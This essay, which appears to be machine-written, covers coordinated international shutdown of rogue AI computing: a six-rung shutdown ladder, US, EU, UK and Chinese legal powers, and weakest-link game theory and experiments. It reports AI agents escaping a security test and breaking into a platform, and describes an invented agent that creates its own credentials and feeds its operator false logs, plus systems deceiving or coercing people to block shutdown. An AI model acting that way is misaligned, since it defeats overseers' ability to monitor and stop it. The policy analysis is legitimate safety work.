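# Coordinated Emergency Action against Rogue AI Computing and the Problem of the Defecting State

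## What a global emergency stop would involve

An emergency stop is a rapid, coordinated shutdown or isolation of specified AI computing in several countries. Governments would want one if an AI system escaped the control of the people responsible for it and kept running on hardware in more than one jurisdiction. No group of states has attempted one. Lawmakers have mostly discussed a domestic version, usually called a "kill switch". The discussion became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, two members of the US Congress had proposed a shutdown law, as Rozen reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

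A *rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside the control of both its developer (the firm that trained it) and its operator (whoever is running it). *Rogue compute* is any hardware that runs a rogue AI or that its owner keeps running in breach of an emergency stop. *Defection* is a state's failure to carry out its part of a stop. A state that defects openly is a *hold-out state*. A state can also defect in secret, or because it lacks the staff, laws or equipment to do what it promised.

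Researchers more often use the term "loss of control". Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined it in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, and distinguish loss of control from misuse and malfunction. When a criminal misuses an AI system or the system malfunctions, somebody is still in charge of it and a government can order that person to act, but with a rogue AI it may be unclear whom to order.

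### Three different targets

People who call for a kill switch may want to stop quite different things. The simplest target is one system in a known building. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who says a local cutoff is probably trivial to engineer: "You literally unplug a cable." In that case, only the country hosting the hardware has to act.

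An AI with copies in many countries is much harder to stop, because the copies have to be found before anyone can switch them off. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced the original. Vermeer called a global cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do", and in a study for RAND judged existing technical tools unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide.

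A third possible target is all AI training above a set size, anywhere in the world. There may be no rogue AI yet. Governments would be halting training because they feared what the next run might produce, and they would be dealing with firms that have addresses, electricity contracts and lawyers. Compute would become rogue only if its owner kept training after the stop, perhaps with a government's approval. The hardware is easier to find than scattered copies of an AI, since the largest runs need large sites. Getting its owners to comply may well be harder, because they have done nothing wrong and stand to lose a great deal.

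### The ladder of responses

For a system that has escaped inside one country, Colgan and colleagues arrange the available responses in six escalating steps. The last is cutting the electricity, which is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Who controls it | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer; firm deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
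| 2. Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer; cloud provider | The system holds passwords, access tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
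| 5. Forced network disconnection | Carriers of internet traffic; internet exchanges; landlords of shared data centre space | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility; grid operator; government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

Some figures are available for the first rung. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded, with 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face break-in. An AI monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the suspect activity unless they can identify a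 false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That much warning would be useful if the next system is no better at hiding its activity.

Colgan and colleagues use an invented case to show how the more precise interventions can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It also gives the firm false logs,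 so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The remaining points of intervention are the building and its connections. If the private firms will not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. They call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

The upper rungs can fail in four ways: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned its owners' credentials and monitoring against them, or officials may not agree in time that anyone has lost control. All four are unlikely to happen together by accident, but Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause each of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. They concede that a shutdown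 is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups shutdown measures by what they act on rather than by order of escalation. Its "intervention levels" range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may not be the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions, which differ greatly in collateral damage. A network operator can block one address or sever the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

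Different incidents therefore call for different ways of stopping them. Against a criminal using a commercial model, it may be enough to filter internet addresses or restrict access to the model's programming interface. An agent that has left its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broad interventions at once, by owners of different systems who have never had to coordinate. Before issuing any order, officials would have to work out where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to halt it, who owns the mechanism for doing so and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An order to "shut it down", sent to thirty governments, would be too vague to be much use. One government might have to close a data centre while another revokes accounts and a third blocks traffic, and none of these actions could replace the others.

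### Who can order a shutdown today

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped system by cutting its power. Several bills would give officials other powers. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a House bill backed by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Act would allow the Secretary to order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down.

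Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage would count as a covered incident. So would interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or the system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines very broadly as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

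The bill covers fewer machines than its name suggests. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, although the Secretary could revise those definitions by rule. It would require capabilities that the company itself holds, which puts the bill on the second and third rungs of the Brown ladder. A stolen copy on a stranger's servers might be outside any covered company's control. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

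The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall wrote about it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress.

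The Senate has its own proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, tried to advance it by unanimous consent in September but failed. A single objection defeats such a request, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected. Bolt (2026) agreed with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

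On 18 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been in a bill he vetoed in 2024, as Kuang noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order did not create a power to shut anything down. Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise on recommendations, and one proposal before them would require companies to build an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

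Recommendations released on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would, if adopted, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would be closer to a limit on training than to a kill switch.

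Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act was not written for a global emergency stop, and this power applies to what companies put on the European market. It relies on the provider responding to the Commission, and gives the Commission no direct control over a data centre running an escaped copy.

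The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* gives the objection that superintelligent systems would come from the United States anyway. Ministers have a general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property. Parliament had floods, epidemics and terrorism in mind, and a data centre owner might well contest the use of this power.

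Chinese law gives officials broader powers. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials temporarily restrict network communications in a chosen region in response to a major public security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. This second power is on the fifth rung of the Brown ladder. Colgan and colleagues describe the American legal authorities for that rung as ill-suited, untested or both.

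### What a border adds

The Brown paper covers only US domestic authority, and much of its ladder depends on that authority. Within one country, a court or minister can eventually compel data centres, carriers and utilities to act. Between countries, the nearest equivalent is a binding UN Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The House bill would let American officials investigate incidents abroad only when "consistent with applicable law", which in practice means with the host country's cooperation.

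States also have no shared definition of the emergency that would trigger a stop. RAND's definition of loss of control requires potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the House bill, ten deaths would be enough, as would a system pursuing an unintended goal without harming anyone. California's recommendations would let state officials decide which systems are dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Even within one country, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Two governments could therefore examine the same logs and disagree in good faith about whether there was an emergency.

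When an AI system runs in the country where it was developed, one government has authority over both the developer, who understands the model, and the operator of the data centre. When it runs abroad, that authority is split between two states. The developer's state may know what the system can do but have no means of switching off a foreign data centre. The host state can send police to the data centre but may have no way to check the warning for itself. It has to accept the losses from a shutdown on the word of a foreign government, possibly a rival, even though the profits from the system went elsewhere.

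A stop does not need every state to take part. A hundred countries could refuse without affecting it if none of them hosted a copy of the system. A single country with one copy might defeat everyone else's action by refusing, depending on what that copy could do from there and how long the other states had to respond.

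## Weakest-link public goods and the power of the least contributor

A successful emergency stop would be a public good, because it would protect every country, including those that had done nothing for it, and one country's safety would not reduce another's. Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the smallest contribution determines the amount of some public goods, which he called *weakest-link* goods. He illustrated this with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. As Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each islander can build a dyke against the rising sea, but the water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. Everyone therefore has only as much protection as the islander who built least provides.

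Public goods usually suffer from free riding, in which people enjoy what others provide and contribute little themselves. Hirshleifer argued that people have much less reason to free ride on a weakest-link good, since an islander who skimps on his dyke floods his own house. He thought that disasters come close to weakest-link conditions, because a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in them. By the same reasoning, states facing a rogue AI might cooperate better than they do on most issues.

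### How contributions combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a city to show how much a shared result depends on the way separate efforts combine. The defence may depend on the total work put into the city's wall, or on the height of the wall at its lowest point. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest may matter. In the table below, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n parties.

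| Type of good | Level that everyone enjoys | Result if three parties contribute 2, 5 and 9 | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | Dykes on Anarchia |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 9 | Finding a vaccine |
| Threshold | A fixed benefit if x₁ + … + xₙ is at least T; otherwise nothing | The full benefit if T is 15; nothing if T is 20 | A bridge that costs a set sum to build |
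| Weaker-link | w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, where x₍₁₎ is the smallest contribution and the weights fall from first to last | 6.75 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ | Eradicating a crop pest |

The weighted formula in the last row comes from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to his original paper. The formula gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With weights between these two cases, the smallest contribution matters most, but contributions above the minimum still help.

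Most international problems seem to lie in this middle range. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, write that the pure weakest-link and best-shot forms are uncommon among the problems countries share. Their examples of weaker-link goods include protecting a shared network from computer viruses and enforcing treaties against smuggling. A country that polices its ports better than its neighbours will still stop some contraband.

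Brooks doubts that even Anarchia fits the pure weakest-link rule. Suppose two people share a square island, each owning half. If one of them builds nothing, the other can still protect his own half by adding a length of dyke across the middle. The two may end up building five lengths where four would have done, but his safety no longer depends on his neighbour. Brooks finds similar exceptions in other stock examples, such as the wartime Atlantic convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship. Convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing without an escort because it was fast enough to evade submarines. A country that could shield itself from a rogue AI abroad, perhaps by cutting some of its own network links, would likewise be hurt less by the host state's refusal.

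### Why doubt replaces free riding

For the pure case, a simple model shows what each state would do. Each state receives b for every unit of the smallest contribution and pays c for every unit of its own, with b greater than c. State i's payoff is:

b × min(x₁, …, xₙ) − c × xᵢ

Let m be the smallest contribution among the other states. If state i gives more than m, each unit above m costs c and brings no benefit, so the state does better by reducing its contribution to m. If it gives less than m, its own contribution is the minimum, so each extra unit up to m costs c and brings a benefit of b, and the state does better by raising its contribution to m. Its best reply is therefore to give exactly m.

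An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Here, any common level of contribution is an equilibrium, from nothing to the most the states can give. At a common level x, each state is left with (b − c)x, which rises with x, so every state prefers the highest level.

Suppose b is 2 and c is 1, and every state contributes 10. Each has a net gain of 10. If one state cuts its contribution to 3, its net gain falls to 3. The others still contribute 10 but receive a benefit of only 6, so each loses 4. They end up worse off than the state that contributed less, and worse off than if they had contributed nothing.

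With a summation good, the temptation is different. Suppose two states each have one unit to keep or contribute, and each unit contributed gives 0.6 units of benefit to each state. If both contribute, each gains 0.2. But whatever the other does, a state is 0.4 better off keeping its unit, so neither contributes and both gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The weakest-link game is an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. A state in an assurance game has no wish to exploit its partners, but it may still hold back because it fears that one of them will, or that one of them has the same fear about it.

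Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest level, since it is best for all. Varian gives one reason they might. If the parties act in turn and can see earlier choices, the first can safely choose the highest level because the rest will then do best by matching it, so the lower equilibria disappear. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play in turn and reported results that fitted the theory well. But Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, say that experiments have not supported the general assumption that groups find the equilibrium best for everyone. Acting in turn also takes time, and an AI system that could watch the first few countries shut down their computing would have warning of the rest.

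Hirshleifer's optimism also depends on the good being a pure weakest-link good. Arce and Sandler show that a small departure from this case can bring free riding back. In their first example, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 a unit. The gross benefit to each country is 2 if one gives one unit and the other none, 3 if one gives two and the other none, 4 if both give one, 6 if one gives two and the other one, and 8 if both give two. This game has seven equilibria. In three of them the countries give equal amounts, and the best of these is the one where both give two units and each nets 4. In the other four, one country gives less than the other.

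The second example changes three of the benefits slightly. A single unit from one country now brings 3 rather than 2, two units from one country bring 3.5 rather than 3, and two units from one country alongside one from the other bring 6.5 rather than 6. A country that expects its partner to give two units now does better by giving one (a net 4.5) than by giving two (a net 4), so the best outcome, in which both give two, is no longer an equilibrium. If neither country randomises, the only equilibria left are those in which one country gives a single unit and the other gives nothing. When the choice is just between giving one unit and giving none, the game is Chicken, in which each side wants the other to contribute and both do badly if neither does.

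Cornes and Hartley reach a similar result with a smoother formula that can be adjusted from the ordinary sum towards the weakest-link rule. Suppose n identical states all contribute the same amount. Under the pure weakest-link rule, a state that cuts its contribution by one unit lowers the good by one unit. Under the smooth formula, even one very close to the pure rule, the first small cut lowers the good by only about 1/n as much. Each state therefore loses less by cutting its contribution than it would under the pure rule, so it gives less. In one of their examples, every state has 100 units of wealth and the best common level is 50, but the equilibrium is near 33 for two states, 9 for ten and 5 for twenty. With many states, a good that is almost a weakest-link good can be in much shorter supply than Hirshleifer's argument suggests.

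### Twenty states, all or nothing

An emergency stop may fail if even one country refuses to take part, because a single surviving copy of the AI could be enough to undo it, however thoroughly the other countries acted. Suppose that each of n states loses c by complying and gains b only if all n comply. A state that refuses avoids the loss but gains nothing, because its refusal makes the stop fail.

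If each of the other states complies with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that all n − 1 of them comply is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times, or qⁿ⁻¹. A state that complies can expect b × qⁿ⁻¹ − c. This is at least zero, so that complying pays, only if:

q ≥ (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The two-state case is a textbook game, which Brooks reproduces with a benefit b of 2 and a cost c of 1. If both states contribute, each nets 1, and a state that contributes alone loses 1. Each should contribute if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to. As the number of states grows, the confidence each needs in every other state rises quickly.

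| Cost of complying as a share of the benefit (c/b) | 2 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 77% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 60% | 78% |

Suppose each of 20 states independently has a 95% chance of complying, which would be remarkably high for most international agreements. The chance that all 20 comply is only 36%, and each state faces a 38% chance that the other 19 comply. If the burden of complying is half the benefit of success, a state needs that chance to be at least 50%, so it would refuse. The other states can make the same calculation, so compliance would fall below 95%.

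A larger benefit makes states more willing to try. If success is worth a hundred times what a state loses by complying, it should comply even when it thinks each of the others is only 80% reliable. But if each of the 20 states is in fact 80% reliable, all of them will comply in only about one attempt in a hundred. For a 90% chance of success, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. A larger benefit can overcome reluctance, but it cannot help a government that has no legal power over its data centres or cannot find the right one.

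These figures are more pessimistic than they need to be, for two reasons. First, they assume that states fail independently. If the 5% chance of refusal came entirely from a shared doubt, such as whether the alarm was genuine, the states would all comply or all refuse, and the stop would succeed 95% of the time. Second, they may count too many states. Only *pivotal* states, those whose refusal alone would turn success into failure, count towards n, and there might be only four of these if a rogue AI had copies in four countries.

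The stop is also more likely to succeed if it can survive a few refusals. If 20 states are each 95% likely to comply, a stop that needs only 18 of them succeeds 92% of the time. But this makes the stop a threshold good and brings back free riding, because a state that refuses may still benefit. Suppose the burden of complying equals a quarter of the benefit a state gets from success. When all 20 are needed, a state's compliance decides the outcome if the other 19 comply, which happens 38% of the time, so complying is worthwhile. When 18 are enough, its compliance decides the outcome only if exactly 17 of the others comply. The chance of that is about 18%, so a self-interested state would refuse.

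### When states differ

So far every state has had the same costs and stakes. When costs or stakes differ, each state has its own preferred level of the good, the level it would choose if all the others were sure to match it. Cornes and Hartley prove that every common level up to the lowest preferred level is an equilibrium, and no higher level is. The least willing state therefore sets the maximum for everyone, and Varian identifies it as the state with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

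Adding states that differ from one another usually lowers this ceiling, because each newcomer may have higher costs than any state before it, but adding identical states does not. Varian found that when parties benefit equally, the ceiling depends on the highest cost in the group, while the best level for the group depends on the average cost. In his 1985 correction, Hirshleifer placed the best level for two unequal parties between the levels that each would prefer. Going up to it would make the less willing party worse off, so that party would need compensation.

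A state may be the least willing because it is poor. Vicary (1990) extended Hirshleifer's analysis to let the parties pay one another. *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur 1999) works out when a self-interested richer country would gain by paying a poorer one. The good's level depends on how much the poorer country chooses to spend on it. To raise the level by one unit, the richer country must give the poorer one enough money to buy another unit, and must also buy another unit itself.

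Suppose one country has 100 units of wealth and another has 20, and that the welfare of each is its private spending multiplied by the level of the good. Each would ideally spend half its wealth on the good. The poor country contributes 10. The rich country would prefer a level of 50 but also contributes 10, because anything more would be wasted. If the rich country gives the poor one 20 units, the poor country's contribution doubles to 20 and the rich country matches it. The rich country's welfare rises from 900 to 1,200, even though its private spending falls from 90 to 60, and the poor country's welfare rises from 100 to 400. With these preferences, the rich country gains from a transfer only if it starts out more than twice as wealthy as the poor one.

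The case for transfers between countries depends heavily on the aggregation rule. For a best-shot good, Jayaraman and Kanbur find that the richer country should spend the money on the good itself. For a summation good that both countries produce at the same cost, a transfer usually changes nothing, because the recipient's contribution rises by exactly as much as the donor's falls.

In the model, the poorer country can spend the money as it likes. The donor would get more for its money by tying the payment to the good, but that would require a contract with penalties for breach. The donor may not want to enforce those penalties, because in a weakest-link problem, withdrawing support from a failing partner also lowers the donor's own protection.

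Helping the weakest state is itself a public good, so when several rich countries could pay for it, each has a reason to wait for another to do so. A country gains nothing by skimping on its own contribution, but it can still free ride on the help others give the weakest state. Todd Sandler's *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges* (2016) describes this as a common result when countries differ in wealth, and Sandler is less optimistic about weakest-link goods for that reason. Sandler thinks a capable country is most likely to come forward when it stands to gain much more than the others.

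A state can also be the weakest link because it has much to lose or little to gain from complying. In the all-or-nothing example, suppose 19 states each gain 2 from success and pay 1 to comply, while the twentieth gains 1 and pays 3. The twentieth would refuse even if it were certain the others would comply, and its refusal would deprive each of them of a net benefit of 1. The others could cover its loss of 2 by each paying it just over 0.1, but it can ask for much more because its compliance is worth up to 19 to them in total.

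Another state, which would have gained from the stop anyway, might then claim to be in the same position and ask for the same terms. If the others refuse, it does best to comply, since holding out would hurt it too. But they may not be able to tell whether it is bluffing, and if they wrongly assume that a state is, the stop would fail. Arce and Sandler considered only identical countries, partly because unequal ones have a motive to misrepresent what they want.

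Uncertainty about one another's costs can reduce states' effort even when none of them is bluffing. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, consider countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them in the least guarded place. Each country knows its own costs but not the others'. Extra effort helps only if every other country does at least as much, so each country weighs the benefit by the probability that they all will, and does less than it would if it knew their costs. Every equilibrium falls short of what the countries could achieve with full information.

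The shortfall can be large. In one of their examples, the benefit of an extra unit starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero when the good reaches its maximum level. Suppose most countries have low costs, averaging about 0.09 a unit, but a few have much higher ones. With two countries, the expected level in the best equilibrium is, by their formulas, 82% of the maximum, against 83% if costs were public, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the costs themselves. With ten countries, the level would be 50% even if costs were public, and the countries' doubt about one another's costs lowers it to 9%.

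Talking before acting can help. If the countries can tell each other their exact costs, Barbieri and Malueg find an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and do as well as if the costs had been public. If secrecy limits them to saying whether their situation is favourable or unfavourable, no equilibrium exists in which they all do this honestly.

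## What experiments show about weakest-link groups

In a pure weakest-link game, nobody gains by giving less than the others. If players understand the rules and their group still does badly, it is probably because they doubt one another. Economists have paid students to play such games to measure how much this doubt can hurt a group.

Harrison and Hirshleifer found little free riding in groups of two when the players took turns. When both players submitted sealed bids at the same time, the groups got only part of the way to the best outcome.

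Larger groups did much worse in the experiment that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put students at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16. Each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, called an effort, without talking to anyone. A student's earnings for the round, in dollars, were:

0.20 × (smallest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

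Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the smallest effort, and the same group played again.

Efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that the smallest effort was 1 in all seven groups from the fourth round on. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had dropped to 1, according to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). These students would have earned nearly twice as much if everyone had chosen 7.

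The students understood the game. In a second phase, the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never cost a student anything. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the experimenters then restored the original cost, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds.

The experimenters also split students into pairs, with the original payoffs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of students reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend, so playing in pairs was not enough to bring students to 7. Crawford thinks that only students in fixed pairs made choices partly to influence their partner's later choices. One student could keep choosing 7 at a loss for a few rounds until the other followed. In a group of 15, a player who tries this achieves nothing unless all the others follow.

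Weber collected results from several studies of this game. The table gives the smallest effort in each group by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Smallest effort was 7 (best) | Smallest effort was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Harrison and Hirshleifer's players therefore had an easier task than van Huyck's large groups, because each had only one partner to worry about and, in the more successful version, the second player did not have to guess what the first would do. Group size matters through the same arithmetic as in the all-or-nothing stop. Effort cost half of what it could earn, so to choose effort level 7 over 1, a student had to be 50% sure that a single partner would also choose 7, but about 95% sure of each of fifteen partners. A stop could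 thus be fairly easy to coordinate between two host countries but fail across sixteen, even if all sixteen wanted it.

Crawford explains why the large groups kept falling. When the smallest effort sets everyone's result, one low choice makes low effort pay better for everyone in the group, and the others learn to follow. With randomly changing pairs, in Crawford's simplified version of the game, low effort pays better only once more than half the population has switched to it. In other experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Those groups, most of them with nine members, settled at their starting median and did not collapse. A stop that could still work after a few failures should likewise be less vulnerable to doubt, though it would encourage free riding.

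### What restores cooperation

Weber tried building large groups slowly. Each payoff was $0.40 lower than van Huyck's, so a student who chose 7 could lose money. Five groups that started with twelve members all fell to 1. Other sessions started with two students, and the rest joined at announced times, almost always one by one, until there were twelve. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the smallest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. Three of the nine groups were still at 7 when they reached twelve members, three had fallen to 1, and the other three were at 3, 4 and 5. In three more sessions, newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

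States could do the equivalent by having two or three countries practise shutdowns together, then slowly admitting others and showing them the results. Secret exercises would be more like the sessions that failed. The right speed for growing a group also seems hard to judge. When Weber let students acting as managers set the pace, all four expanded too fast at first. Two of them started again more slowly and got groups of twelve to 6 and 7. In an emergency, states would have no time to build a group this way, and the locations of the AI's copies would determine which states had to take part.

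Raising the rewards for coordination can also help. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied small groups in a game framed as work in a company. Efforts rose when they increased the initially low rewards, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached a higher level, cutting the rewards again had little effect. This suggests that richer countries could pay a few important host states to prepare for a stop, and that the habit might outlast the payments. It would be risky to expect the same of a large coalition, because Van Huyck's groups of 14 to 16 fell back to low effort as soon as effort became costly again, even though nearly all their members had just been choosing 7.

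Earlier experiments found that communication reliably helped only very small groups, but a more recent one found that it also helped groups of ten. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), every member had to contribute at least 15 tokens to prevent a loss for the whole group. Without communication, 30% of groups succeeded. When members could first announce what they would give and suggest what the group should give, 90% succeeded. The pledges were not binding, but 77% of players gave exactly what they had promised. Governments could exchange similar pledges within hours if they already had a channel for it and agreed on what each had to do.

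Letting players choose their partners worked best. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) had groups of 8 and 24 play 30 rounds using van Huyck's payoff table. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In others, two players interacted only if both agreed to, and a player's result depended on the smallest effort among that player's own partners. Players with fewer partners earned proportionately less, and a player with none earned nothing.

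When players could freely choose their partners, everyone in nine of the ten groups of 8 chose an effort of 7 within ten rounds. In groups of 24 with the same freedom, at least 98.6% of players chose 7 in each round from the ninth to the second-to-last. In groups of 24 without it, the smallest effort was 1 in every round.

Exclusion explains the difference. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that were active fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, as players who chose high efforts dropped those who chose low ones. Most of the dropped players then raised their efforts, and their former partners took them back. From the eleventh round on, at least 97% of possible partnerships were active. In the groups of 8, players who dropped a partner lowered their own immediate earnings about half the time. In the version published as *Efficient coordination in weakest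 link games* (2016), partner choice improved results even when exclusion did not materially harm the excluded player.

States could copy only part of this. In the experiment, players who dropped a partner were no longer affected by that partner's low effort. A rogue AI running in an excluded country could still harm the countries that had excluded it, unless they could block every route out of that country. Exclusion also took several rounds to work, and an emergency may allow only one. Exclusion looks more useful before an emergency, for instance if states had to pass regular shutdown drills to stay in a group whose benefits they valued.

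### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the minimum-effort game, the benefit rises a little with each extra unit that everyone contributes. An emergency stop may be more like a threshold good, which brings no benefit until contributions reach a certain level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups of ten who had to contribute enough in total to avoid a catastrophe. When players knew the threshold, 80% of groups reached it, compared with 7% when players knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

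Carlsson and colleagues ran a closely similar game, and its payoffs show why uncertainty about the threshold can discourage contributions. Each player has 20 tokens. The first ten a player contributes cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed returns €0.05 to each member, and everyone loses €15 if the group misses the threshold. If the threshold is 150 and the group has contributed 149 tokens, a player who adds one more avoids losing €15. Suppose instead that the threshold could be any whole number from 100 to 200, all equally likely. One more token then has only a 1 in 101 chance of being the one that reaches the threshold, which is worth about €0.15. With the €0.05 return, the giver gets back about €0.20 for a token that costs €0.50, and does better by keeping it. Uncertainty about the damage does not weaken the incentive in this way. If the loss is equally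 likely to be €10 or €20, preventing it is still worth €15 on average.

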